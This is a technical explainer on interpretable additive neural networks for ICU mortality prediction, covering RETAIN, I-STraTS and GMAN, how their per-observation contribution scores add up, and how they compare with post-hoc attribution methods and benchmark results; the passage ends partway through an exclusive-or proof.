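# Time-series models that split a prediction into one contribution per observation, and the variable rankings built from them

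## Background: predicting from irregular measurements, and what a contribution score is

A contribution score is the amount that one recorded measurement adds to or subtracts from a predictive model's output. Most neural networks don't produce such a score, because their layers mix the inputs together. Some time-series networks are designed so that their last step is a sum with one term for each measurement, and that term is the measurement's contribution score. RETAIN, a 2016 network for records of hospital visits, works this way, and so does I-STraTS, a later network for intensive-care data. Researchers can then average the terms for each variable and present the result as a ranking of the variables that matter most. How much such a ranking establishes depends on details of the model that the ranking does not show.

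### The task and its data

A common test case is predicting, from the first day or two of measurements in an intensive care unit (ICU), whether a patient will die before leaving hospital. Tipirneni and Reddy (2022) introduced I-STraTS in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They selected 44,812 stays in which an adult was still alive after 24 hours and trained their models on the measurements from those 24 hours. The patient died in hospital in 9.7% of the stays.

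Other groups wait 48 hours. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) applied that rule to the newer MIMIC-IV database and kept 31,142 of 65,366 first stays, of which 13.4% ended in death. Most of the excluded patients left the unit early and survived, but 1,994 died there before the cut-off. Such models therefore estimate risk only among people who have already survived the first day or two in the unit, and explanations of their output apply only to those people.

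The variables are measured at very different rates. Heart rate comes from a monitor almost every hour, while a laboratory value exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Shukla and Marlin (2019), in *Interpolation-Prediction Networks for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, found 0.90 heart-rate readings per hour in MIMIC-III, against 0.10 for glucose and 0.04 for pH, which is about one reading every 25 hours. An hourly table of Tipirneni and Reddy's 129 variables would have 3,096 cells for the first day. The average stay has 401 measurements, so at least 87% of the cells would be empty. The data are similarly sparse in PhysioNet's *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (2012), an open competition with 12,000 ICU stays and 37 variables, each of which may appear once, many times or never in a record. Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026), in *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series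 with Missing Observations*, report that 22 of the 37 have a missing rate above 90%.

One remedy is to fill the empty cells, for instance by carrying the last value forward. This makes the model's output harder to explain, because it may then depend partly on values that nobody measured.

The gaps are also informative about the patient, because a worried doctor orders more tests. Nie and colleagues trained a classifier only on the pattern of filled and empty cells. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for sepsis in a 2019 PhysioNet dataset and 0.71 for death in hospital in the 2012 data. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

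The timing and frequency of measurements can improve predictions at one hospital without improving them at others. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital, with and without features for these patterns. On later patients from the same hospital, the features raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. On 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals, they brought no clear benefit (0.819 without them, 0.818 with them). A lactate measurement's score may thus reflect the lactate level or the decision to measure it, and that decision depends on local habits.

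Another way to avoid empty cells is to drop the table and store only the observations that were made. Each observation becomes a triplet of time, variable and value, such as (03:00, lactate, 4.0), and a patient's record becomes a set of any number of triplets. The PhysioNet competition's software already passed records to some of the competing programs as three lists, for time, parameter and value. One 85-year-old woman in Tipirneni and Reddy's data has 380 triplets from her first day, covering 58 variables, with no placeholders for the rest.

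### A prediction as a sum: logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest model whose predictions are sums of contributions. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and so arrives at the log-odds z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability p:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),  p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2.75 to 94%. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, not the probability scale. An extra contribution of 1.0 raises a patient's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 94% to just under 98%.

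The table shows a model with three inputs, applied to a patient aged 70 with a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a heart rate of 100. All the numbers are invented. The last column measures each input relative to an average patient, aged 65, with a lactate of 2 mmol/L and a heart rate of 85.

| Input | Coefficient | Contribution, counted from zero | Contribution, counted from the average patient |
|---|---|---|---|
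| Age, 70 | 0.04 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| Lactate, 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Heart rate, 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Constant | | −6.00 | −1.75 |
| Log-odds | | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Both columns add up exactly and give a probability of 35%, but age comes first in one and lactate in the other. The rankings differ only because the columns use different reference points, the input values that count as contributing zero. Counting from zero compares the patient with someone whose age, lactate and heart rate are all zero, which is rarely the comparison a doctor has in mind.

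If the lactate were 1 instead of 4, the log-odds would fall by 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, whichever reference point we chose. The same change would have the same effect for every other patient, young or old, because the coefficient is the same for everyone. We can therefore use the same coefficient, 0.40, to explain the patient's score, describe the variable in general and predict the effect of a change.

Logistic regression, though a much older method, can also perform nearly as well as deep networks on some data. Nie and colleagues summarized each variable by the mean and spread of its values and the mean and spread of the changes between consecutive values. Logistic regression on these four summaries reached an AUROC of 0.843 on the 2012 mortality data, against 0.851 for the best deep network in their comparison. On the sepsis data the gap was much wider, 0.795 against 0.892. The summaries also limit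 how well a prediction can be explained, because a coefficient for "mean lactate" cannot single out an individual reading, such as one taken at 3 a.m.

### What a deep network changes

In a deep network, the effect of a lactate of 4 may depend on the blood pressure, the hour, and whether an earlier reading was higher or lower. This flexibility is the reason for using such a network, but it means that no single coefficient describes the effect of lactate for all patients, and in general the output no longer splits into one term per input.

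Additive networks recover the split, though not the fixed coefficient. They do so with three components.

The first step turns each triplet into an embedding, e_i, a vector that represents observation i. In Tipirneni and Reddy's design, the embedding is the sum of three vectors. The first comes from a lookup table with an entry for each variable, a small network computes the second from the time, and another computes the third from the value. Their embeddings had up to 50 numbers. The example here uses two, again invented, with (2.0, −0.2) for the lactate reading and (−1.0, 0.2) for a heart-rate reading.

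Next the model has to pool the embeddings, because records vary in length while the output layer needs a vector of fixed size. It takes a weighted average. With attention, a small network computes a raw number a_i for each observation, and the softmax function converts these numbers into weights that are positive and sum to one:

α_i = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_n))

If the raw numbers are 1.1 for lactate and 0 for heart rate, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the pooled vector is (1.25, −0.10).

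The linear output layer works like logistic regression, with the entries of the pooled vector as its inputs. Suppose its weight vector is (1, 2) and its constant is −2.05. The log-odds are then 1.25 − 0.20 − 2.05 = −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 27%.

Applying the output weights to each embedding before pooling gives the same result. Lactate gets an observation score s_i of 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, and heart rate gets −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. Multiplying each observation score by its weight α_i gives the contribution score α_i × s_i, which is 1.2 for lactate and −0.15 for heart rate. The contribution scores and the constant again add up to −1.0.

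The example also shows why attention weights are a poor substitute for contribution scores. An attention weight is never negative, so the 0.25 for heart rate does not show that this reading lowers the predicted risk. In *Position*, a paper on interpretability in time-series models, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) conclude from a longer debate that attention weights are not, in general, a reliable explanation of a model's reasoning.

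Unlike the weights, contribution scores can be positive or negative, but each score still includes the weight as a factor. Adding a temperature reading whose raw number is also 0 lowers the weight of lactate from 0.75 to 0.60. This lowers lactate's contribution from 1.2 to 0.96, although neither its value nor its embedding has changed.

### Built-in explanations and post-hoc attribution

A contribution score of this kind is a built-in explanation, because it is one of the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Post-hoc attribution instead applies a separate method to a finished model of any design to divide its output among the inputs. De Felice and colleagues object that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee that the patterns they find are the ones the model uses. They also criticize built-in explanations, because a model can be easy to follow as a computation and still use quantities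 that mean nothing to a doctor or an engineer. They call this semantic opacity. The two entries of the lactate embedding above are an example.

Two post-hoc methods are the usual points of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced one of them, integrated gradients. The method requires a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Each feature's attribution is its change in value from the baseline to the actual input, multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line. The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline.

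*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so an input's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the actual prediction.

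The two methods agree for the log-odds of a logistic regression. Integrated gradients reproduces the last column of the table if the baseline is the average patient, and SHAP does so if the inputs are independent of each other. For other functions the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input, whereas the Shapley calculation that underlies SHAP assigns half to each. In both cases the contributions add up exactly to the rise. But resetting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, and neither method gives both inputs a contribution of 1. An exact sum therefore does not determine how to divide the credit or what would happen if an input changed.

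Integrated gradients, SHAP and contribution scores all explain one prediction at a time. Logistic regression has a coefficient for each variable that applies to every prediction. A deep network has no such coefficient, so a general statement about a variable has to come from aggregating many single explanations into an importance index, which gives one number per variable. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated that SHAP would need about 300 hours to explain a mortality model's predictions for 137,778 patients, and used samples of roughly 1,000 instead. Contribution scores are built into the model and need almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. This makes it feasible to rank variables over a whole hospital population, although the ranking still has to be interpreted.

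For the logistic regression in the table, all of this was easy. For an additive deep network, a reader who meets a table of contribution scores or a ranking of variables needs to be able to answer three questions:

1. Is the sum exact, so that the scores and the constant reproduce the model's log-odds for every record with nothing left over?
2. What does the ranking measure, given that values, attention weights, reference points and the frequency of testing can all affect it?
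3. Does either the scores or the ranking describe how the output would change if the input changed, for example if the lactate had been 1 instead of 4, or if nobody had measured it?

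## Building a model whose output is a sum over observations

A network's architecture determines whether its contribution scores add up exactly to the log-odds. Training does not affect this, so a network designed to produce an exact sum does so even before it is trained.

### The design rule

The log-odds split exactly into one term per observation, plus a constant, if the network meets three conditions:

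1. It computes each embedding e_i from observation i alone.
2. It pools the embeddings by a weighted sum.
3. It passes the pooled vector through a linear output layer, and the final sigmoid is the only nonlinear step after the pooling.

Let w be the output layer's weight vector and b its constant. The log-odds are then

z = w · (α_1 e_1 + α_2 e_2 + … + α_n e_n) + b
  = α_1 (w · e_1) + α_2 (w · e_2) + … + α_n (w · e_n) + b

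The two lines are exactly equal. Since w · e_i is the observation score s_i, the terms in the second line are the contribution scores α_i × s_i.

This derivation holds regardless of how the weights are computed. A second network, however large or nonlinear, can compute them from the whole record, and the sum stays exact. Context can affect the output only through the weights, so additive networks use most of their computation to produce them. A weight can also be a vector with a separate number for each entry of the embedding, as in RETAIN, and the output is still a sum of the products.

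The conditions allow each observation to be processed in an arbitrarily complex way, as long as it isn't mixed with other observations. For example, a deep network may turn (03:00, lactate, 4.0) into an embedding if it doesn't also take the patient's blood pressure or an earlier lactate reading as input.

The invented lactate and heart-rate readings from the previous section show how the split fails when a network breaks one of the conditions. The lactate reading had the embedding (2.0, −0.2) and a weight of 0.75, and the heart-rate reading had the embedding (−1.0, 0.2) and a weight of 0.25. The output layer had the weight vector (1, 2) and the constant −2.05. Lactate contributed 1.2 and heart rate −0.15, and adding the constant gave log-odds of −1.0.

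Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the pooled vector before the output layer breaks condition 3. The pooled vector (1.25, −0.10) becomes (1.25, 0), and the log-odds become −0.80. If we instead apply the ReLU to each reading's weighted embedding separately, lactate gets 1.5 and heart rate 0.1, which with the constant add up to −0.45. The difference of 0.35 belongs to neither reading, because it arises only when the ReLU acts on both together. Any rule for dividing it would be a post-hoc attribution.

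A recurrent network violates condition 2. It processes the observations in order and updates a state vector at each step, using a nonlinear function of the old state and the new observation. If only the last state goes to the output layer, the first observation affects the output through all of these updates, so its effect depends on every later observation.

A network that mixes the embeddings before pooling them breaks condition 1. This failure is harder to notice because the terms still add up exactly to the output. Suppose a layer replaces each embedding with 80% of itself plus 20% of the other one. The scores at the two positions are now 1.16 and −0.16, and the weighted terms are 0.87 and −0.04. Together with the constant, they add up to the new log-odds, −1.22. But the 0.87 listed under lactate includes −0.09 that comes from the heart rate, while 0.08 of lactate's effect is listed under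 heart rate. In this simple case we can still separate the two effects, which gives 1.04 for lactate and −0.21 for heart rate. The layers of a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also contain nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which make an exact separation impossible.

### RETAIN: a linear embedding with two sets of weights

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a network designed for records of hospital and clinic visits. Each visit has a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The vector x_j describes visit j and has one entry for every code in the vocabulary. The entry x_jk is 1 if code k appears at visit j and 0 otherwise, so one observation is one code at one visit. For a patient with T visits, the network computes the log-odds in five steps.

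1. It multiplies x_j by a matrix W_emb to get the visit's embedding, v_j = W_emb x_j. The matrix has one column per code, so v_j is the sum of the columns for the codes that appear at the visit.
2. A recurrent network processes the embeddings backwards in time, from v_T to v_1. A linear layer turns its state at each visit into a raw number, and the softmax function turns the raw numbers into the visit weights α_1, …, α_T.
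3. A second recurrent network processes the embeddings in the same backward order. From its state h_j the model computes a vector β_j = tanh(W_β h_j + b_β), which has as many entries as v_j. The tanh function keeps each entry between −1 and 1.
4. The model pools the visits into a context vector, c = α_1 (β_1 ⊙ v_1) + … + α_T (β_T ⊙ v_T), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
5. A linear output layer gives the log-odds, z = W c + b.

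Because each v_j is a sum of columns, the whole expression comes apart into single codes. Writing W_emb[:,k] for column k, we get:

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) x_jk

The sum of these terms over all visits and codes, plus b, is z. When a code is present, x_jk is 1, so the contribution equals the rest of the formula. If the input is a measured value instead, the contribution is that value times the rest of the formula.

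The model processes visits from last to first, by analogy with doctors, who tend to start from the latest visit and work back. This order also lets the model revise the raw number it computes for the first visit as new visits are added, whereas a forward network would compute the same number however many visits followed. The vector β_j therefore depends only on visit j and the visits after it. Earlier visits can affect the weight of visit j only through the softmax, which normalizes the weights across all visits.

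In RETAIN, β lets context change the sign of a code's contribution as well as its size. Without β, the contribution would be α_j times a coefficient W W_emb[:,k] that is the same for every patient. The model would be a logistic regression with an adjustable weight on each visit, and no code could raise the risk for one patient and lower it for another. For example, an invented code might have the column (0.5, 1.0) in W_emb, with an output layer W = (1, 2) and a visit weight α_j = 0.4. If β_j is (0.8, 0.5), the code contributes 0.4 × (0.4 + 1.0) = 0.56. If a different history changes β_j to (0.8, −0.5), the same code contributes 0.4 × (0.4 − 1.0) = −0.24.

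In ordinary attention, a recurrent network computes the vectors that the model pools, and a small network computes the weights. In RETAIN, a linear step computes the pooled vectors, and the recurrent networks compute only the weights. In a variant of RETAIN, Choi and colleagues attached the time of each visit to the embeddings that enter the recurrent networks, but not to the embeddings that the model pools, so visit times affect only the weights. This change raised the AUROC in the test described below by 0.003.

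### How accurate RETAIN was

Choi and colleagues tested the network on records from Sutter Health, a large health system in California. The task was to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure from the codes recorded in the preceding 18 months. They selected 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 controls, with up to ten controls of similar age, sex and location for each case. They held back 15% of the patients for testing.

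| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Number of times each code appears | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network | Number of times each code appears | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network with ordinary attention | Visits in order | 0.8624 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 |
| Recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8706 |

The scores for the last three models each have a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the test does not separate RETAIN from the plain recurrent network. Both are clearly better than logistic regression. Giving the same counts to a nonlinear network closes somewhat less than half of that gap, and the rest closes when the models also receive the visits in order. The network with ordinary attention pools vectors in which a recurrent network has already combined information from different visits, but this extra freedom gave it no advantage in this test.

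The result shows that an additive network can match a recurrent one, but the inputs made the task fairly easy for an additive design. A diagnosis code is either present or absent, and a doctor has already interpreted the patient's measurements in choosing it. A model given raw lactate values has to learn more of that interpretation itself.

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) extended the design for a visual tool in which doctors can explore and edit a patient's history. Its network, RetainEX, has two embedding matrices instead of one. The recurrent networks compute α and β from the first matrix's embeddings, and the model pools the second's. The recurrent networks run forwards and backwards, so a visit's weight can depend on earlier visits too. They also receive the number of days since the previous visit, transformed in three ways. These changes still follow the design rule, because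 each pooled embedding comes from a single code.

On Korean insurance records, RETAIN and a standard recurrent network were again nearly tied at predicting heart failure (63,030 patients), with AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.906. RetainEX reached 0.946 without the time intervals and 0.954 with them. For cataract, the scores were 0.959 for RETAIN, 0.953 for the recurrent network and 0.975 for RetainEX. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement without time intervals to the second embedding matrix. But that version also processes visits in both directions, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

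If a doctor thinks the model undervalues a code, the tool can retrain only the second matrix until the code's contribution rises. This leaves all the α and β values unchanged and takes less than a second. The contribution scores then partly reflect the doctor's opinion.

### I-STraTS: embeddings for measured values

An observation in an ICU record has a continuous value and an exact time, so a matrix with one column per code is not enough. STraTS (Self-supervised Transformer for Time-Series) and its interpretable version, I-STraTS, both use the three-part embedding from the previous section:

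e_i = e_variable + e_value + e_time

Tipirneni and Reddy embed the value and the time with two small networks, each with one hidden layer and the form U tanh(Wx + b). For an embedding of 50 numbers, the hidden layer has seven units. The networks learn smooth curves, so the model doesn't need to sort the values into bins such as "low", "normal" and "high".

The sum has a consequence for the contribution scores. The output layer is linear, so the observation score splits in the same way as the embedding:

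s_i = A(variable) + B(value) + C(time)

A is a fixed number for each variable. B is a curve over the measured value, expressed in standard deviations from the variable's mean. C is a curve over time. The network that produces B receives the standardized value but not the name of the variable, so all 129 variables share one curve. For example, a lactate level and a platelet count that are each two standard deviations above their own means have the same B.

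A higher value should not have the same effect for lactate and platelets, because high lactate is a warning sign, while for platelets the usual warning sign is a low count. In I-STraTS only the weights can make up for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 0.5 times the standardized value and that A and C add up to 1.5 for platelets. A count two standard deviations below the mean then has an observation score of 0.5, and a count two standard deviations above it has a score of 2.5. For the low count to raise the predicted risk more than the high one, its weight has to be more than five times as large. The network that computes the weights can learn this because it receives the combined embedding, which reflects both the variable and the value. But the observation score alone is then misleading about how the model treats platelets, and only the product α_i × s_i describes the reading's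 part in the prediction.

Hsieh, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *MedFuse*, criticize additive embeddings because the value term takes no account of the variable. Their embedding multiplies the two parts instead. It adjusts the value vector with parameters specific to the variable, squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the variable's vector by the result, entry by entry. On the 2012 PhysioNet data, the multiplied embedding reached an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve, explained below) of 0.561, compared with 0.532 for the sum. The confidence intervals of about ±0.055 overlap widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. MedFuse is not an additive network, because a Transformer mixes the embeddings before the output. An additive network could still use this multiplication, since it combines only the variable and the value of one observation.

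In *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025) tested which of the three parts of the STraTS embedding matter, using standard Transformers on the MIMIC-IV database. They trained each version ten times on four tasks. Removing the time part made no statistically significant difference on any task, although the models still had the order of the events. Removing the value part hurt the prediction of death but not of readmission within 30 days, for which the list of events was enough. If an additive model behaves similarly, much of a contribution score may come from A, which raises or lowers the prediction because a measurement is present, whatever its value.

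### Where the Transformer goes

STraTS and I-STraTS both pass the embeddings through two Transformer layers. In each layer, attention compares every observation with every other one and adds a weighted mixture of their vectors to each observation's vector. A small network with a ReLU then transforms every vector. The two layers produce a vector c_i for each observation, which also contains information about the rest of the record. Another small network computes the raw number a_i from c_i, and the softmax turns these numbers into the weights α_i.

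Up to this point the two models are identical. STraTS then pools the mixed vectors, α_1 c_1 + … + α_n c_n, while I-STraTS pools the original embeddings instead, α_1 e_1 + … + α_n e_n. The Transformer in I-STraTS therefore affects the output only through the weights, as the design rule requires.

In STraTS, the terms α_i (w · c_i), one for each position, add up exactly to the time-series part of the log-odds. But each term, like the 0.87 in the example above, is computed from a mixed vector. The term at the position of a lactate reading may depend more on the patient's blood pressure than on lactate, and this can't be determined from the term alone.

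The models also differ in their treatment of demographic data such as age and sex. STraTS passes them together through two nonlinear layers, so their joint effect has its own term in the log-odds but age and sex do not have separate ones. I-STraTS feeds the raw numbers d_1, …, d_D straight into the output layer:

z = w_1 d_1 + … + w_D d_D + α_1 s_1 + … + α_n s_n + b

Age enters I-STraTS as it does logistic regression, with one coefficient for all patients. The weights α_i depend only on the measurements, so age cannot change the contribution of any reading. If a high lactate level is more dangerous in an 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old, the model cannot represent the difference.

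RETAIN and I-STraTS differ in two ways that affect how to read their scores. In I-STraTS, the observation score depends only on the observation's own time, variable and value, and the weight is always positive. A given reading at a given hour therefore has the same sign in every patient's record, and context changes only the size of its contribution. In RETAIN, context can also reverse the sign, through β. The models also differ in how the terms accumulate.

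### A weighted average, not a running total

The softmax weights in I-STraTS sum to one, so the time-series part of the log-odds is a weighted average of the observation scores and always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the record. If a patient has one lactate reading with a score of 1.6 and no other measurements, the weight is 1 and the time-series part is 1.6. With five such readings, each has a weight of 0.2 and contributes 0.32, so the total is still 1.6, whereas an unweighted sum would be 8.0.

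More bad news therefore does not automatically mean a higher predicted risk. As long as the raw numbers of the other observations stay the same, a new reading raises the log-odds only if its observation score is above the current average. In the example with lactate and heart rate, the average was 1.05. Suppose the temperature reading that lowered lactate's weight in the previous section has an observation score of 0.5. Its contribution is 0.10, which looks like a small increase in risk, but the time-series part falls from 1.05 to 0.94. (In I-STraTS, the Transformer would also recompute the raw numbers, which could make the change larger or smaller.)

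The model is also insensitive to the total number of measurements alone. If every triplet in a record appeared twice, each weight would halve and the pooled vector would stay the same. The Transformer's output for each triplet would not change either, since its attention layers also compute weighted averages. The model can still respond to proportions, such as an unusually large share of lactate tests among the measurements. This matters because, as the previous section described, how often doctors order tests gives some indication of how worried they are.

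RETAIN takes a weighted average across visits but adds the codes within each visit. A visit's embedding is the sum of its codes' columns, so a visit with ten codes has ten terms, all multiplied by the same α_j. A second worrying diagnosis at the same visit therefore doesn't directly reduce the weight on the first, but at a separate visit it would leave less weight for the first.

A designer could drop the softmax and let each weight vary freely between 0 and 1. Evidence would then accumulate, but a patient with an unusually large number of measurements could get extreme log-odds for that reason alone. The softmax keeps the output on the same scale for short and long records, but it makes every contribution depend on how many other observations are in the record.

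### What the restriction cost in accuracy

Tipirneni and Reddy compared the two models by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which other papers call AUPRC or estimate as average precision. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. PR-AUC suits rare outcomes. A model that guesses at random scores about the same as the death rate, which is 0.097 in the MIMIC-III data and 0.142 in the 2012 PhysioNet data. The scores below are means over ten runs, each with a different random half of the labelled stays.

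| Model | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| I-STraTS, no pretraining | 0.542 | 0.456 |
| STraTS, no pretraining | 0.546 | 0.467 |
| I-STraTS, pretrained | 0.556 | 0.478 |
| STraTS, pretrained | 0.577 | 0.498 |

With pretraining, the additive restriction reduced performance by 0.021 on one dataset and 0.020 on the other. Without pretraining, the reductions were 0.004 and 0.011, both less than the standard deviation between runs. The pretrained models differed less in AUROC, with 0.887 against 0.891 on MIMIC-III.

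During pretraining, the model receives part of a stay and forecasts the values of each variable over the following two hours. The training error counts only the variables that were measured in those two hours. Forecasting needs no information about the outcome, so the model can learn from every stay in the database, including those outside the mortality task. Tipirneni and Reddy then replaced the forecasting output with the mortality output and continued training. Pretraining changes only the initial parameter values for this second phase, so it leaves the additive structure intact.

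Pretraining on forecasting raised the score of I-STraTS by 0.014 and 0.022 on the two datasets, and that of STraTS by 0.031 on both. Some of the gain may be due to the pretrained models' larger embeddings, which had 50 numbers instead of 32. Tipirneni and Reddy point out that pretrained I-STraTS beats STraTS without pretraining, and conclude that pretraining can compensate for the lower score of the interpretable model. That is true of the scores, but anyone who can pretrain I-STraTS could also pretrain STraTS, which would then score about 0.02 higher.

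In the same experiments, a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, scored 0.559 on MIMIC-III with an hourly table as its input. GRU-D, a variant in which an outdated value gradually moves back towards the variable's average, scored 0.481 on the PhysioNet data. Neither was pretrained, yet both scored slightly higher than even the pretrained I-STraTS. STraTS beat them only with pretraining. I-STraTS therefore offered an exact sum at roughly the accuracy of a good recurrent network, much as RETAIN had done for visit records.

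### How STraTS compares in newer benchmarks

These scores are several years old, and newer papers have used STraTS mainly as a baseline. In the MedFuse paper, Hsieh and colleagues tested it on the first 48 hours of ICU stays. *TraXion* (2026) introduced a network for streams of events, mostly people's movements, and also tested that network on two ICU databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. In *INTERVenE*, Oded and Shahar (2026) predicted six complications, including death, in 57,078 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. Instead of raw values, their network receives medical concepts such as "glucose high" or "glucose falling", each with a start and an end.

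| Source | Data | STraTS | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | MIMIC-III, death | 0.589 | 0.657 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | PhysioNet 2012, death | 0.521 | 0.561 |
| *TraXion* | eICU, death | 0.597 | 0.571 |
| *TraXion* | MIMIC-IV, death | 0.605 | 0.681 |
| Oded and Shahar | MIMIC-IV, six complications | 0.610 | 0.672 |

All the scores are AUPRC or average precision. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the patients and tasks differ. STraTS leads on eICU but trails in the other four rows, usually by more than I-STraTS earlier trailed STraTS.

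The inventors of each new model tested it themselves, which tends to favour it. Hsieh and colleagues tuned MedFuse on their data but ran the older models with the settings from the original papers. Oded and Shahar's network has 1.85 million parameters, about twenty times as many as their version of STraTS, although they report that a compact version kept its lead. They also found that simple statistical categories worked about as well as the medical concepts, so the concepts were not the source of the accuracy. The duration of each state did matter, since the score fell from 0.672 to 0.593 when they shortened every interval to one second.

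Pretraining on forecasting has not helped in every study. In Oded and Shahar's comparison, STraTS scored slightly higher without it (0.627) than with it (0.610), and GRU-D scored 0.621. For death alone, the scores were 0.563 without pretraining and 0.522 with it. The confidence intervals overlap, so pretraining may have made no real difference, but there is no sign of the earlier gain. The supply of labels may explain this. Tipirneni and Reddy trained on half of their labels, and pretraining helped their models more when labels were scarce.

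Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining more systematically in *SLICES*, but they did not test forecasting as a pretraining method or include STraTS. Their best method hides some hours of a record and trains a Transformer to reconstruct the hidden values. On 74,829 stays from MIMIC-IV with all labels available, pretraining this way raised the network's AUPRC for death in hospital from 0.565 to 0.579, but lowered it for acute kidney injury from 0.693 to 0.667.

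The strongest competitors in that benchmark were often much simpler models. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, received only summaries of each variable, such as the extremes, the first and last values and the number of measurements. It scored 0.577 for death in hospital, about the same as the pretrained Transformer, and 0.729 for kidney injury, the best result of any model. Nie and colleagues also found that XGBoost, using their summary features, beat every deep network they compared on mortality data from a 2012 competition. On data from the same competition, however, Hsieh and colleagues found that XGBoost scored lower than STraTS, at 0.498 against 0.521. The choice of summaries may explain some of the disagreement.

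The newer comparisons in the table show that STraTS, the model I-STraTS came from, is no longer among the most accurate. None of them included I-STraTS or measured how much accuracy a current network would lose under the additive restriction. The design rule does not depend on the STraTS embedding or its Transformer. A designer could compute the weights with any of the newer networks and keep the exact sum, provided that each pooled embedding still comes from a single observation.

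## Choosing how much context the model may use

The design rule restricts how a network may compute its embeddings but not what may influence the weights, and networks differ widely in how much context they use. In some, a lactate reading's contribution depends on little besides the reading itself, while in others every measurement in the record can change it. More context lets a model detect more combinations of findings, but it also makes a contribution score from one patient a less reliable guide to the same finding in another.

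### One curve per variable

*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) presents GMAN, a network near the strict end. In its simplest form, GMAN handles each variable separately. A patient's lactate readings form one path from earliest to latest, and the heart-rate readings form another. Each variable has two learned functions. The shape function ψ turns a measured value into a score, so readers can plot it as a curve. The distance function ρ turns the time between two readings into a weight, which may be negative.

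For each reading j, the network adds up the scores of all n readings on the same path, weighted by their distance in time from j:

h_j = ρ(t_1 − t_j) ψ(x_1) + … + ρ(t_n − t_j) ψ(x_n)

It then adds the h_j of all readings on all paths, and the total is the log-odds.

Suppose a patient has two lactate readings six hours apart, with invented scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Let ρ be 1 between a reading and itself, and 0.5 between readings six hours apart in either direction. The first reading gets h_1 = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the second gets h_2 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.9, so lactate contributes 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 in total.

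Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the h_j as the contributions of the individual readings. But 0.4 of the first reading's 0.6 comes from the value of the second. Sorting the same terms by the value they contain avoids this:

contribution of reading k = ψ(x_k) × [ρ(t_k − t_1) + … + ρ(t_k − t_n)]

The two readings now contribute 0.3 and 1.2, which also add up to 1.5. This version follows the design rule, with ψ(x_k) as the observation score and the sum in brackets as the weight. Both versions are exact, but only the second assigns each term to the reading whose value it contains.

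The weight of a lactate reading depends only on the times at which the patient's lactate was measured, not on other lactate values or any other variable. The model can still respond to a rise or fall in lactate, for example by giving the later of two readings a positive weight and the earlier one a negative weight.

Unlike the softmax weights in I-STraTS, these weights do not sum to one, so evidence can accumulate very fast. If ρ were 1 at every distance, ten equal readings would together contribute a hundred times as much as one, because each of the ten scores would enter each of the ten h_j. How often doctors order a test can therefore greatly affect the total.

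The idea of one function per variable comes from generalized additive models, a much older statistical method. *Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting* (2022) had already used neural networks to apply the idea to time series.

### What a plain sum cannot represent

Some findings mean different things in combination than they do alone. For example, suppose the antidote to a poison is toxic to anyone who has not taken the poison. A patient who has taken both or neither is safe, but a patient who has taken only one is in danger. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that no plain sum can represent it, whatever shape functions are used.

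Let the poison add a to the log-odds when it is absent and b when it is present. Let the antidote add c when it is absent and d when it is present. The model predicts danger when the sum exceeds a threshold τ. It then has to satisfy four inequalities:

- neither: a + c < τ
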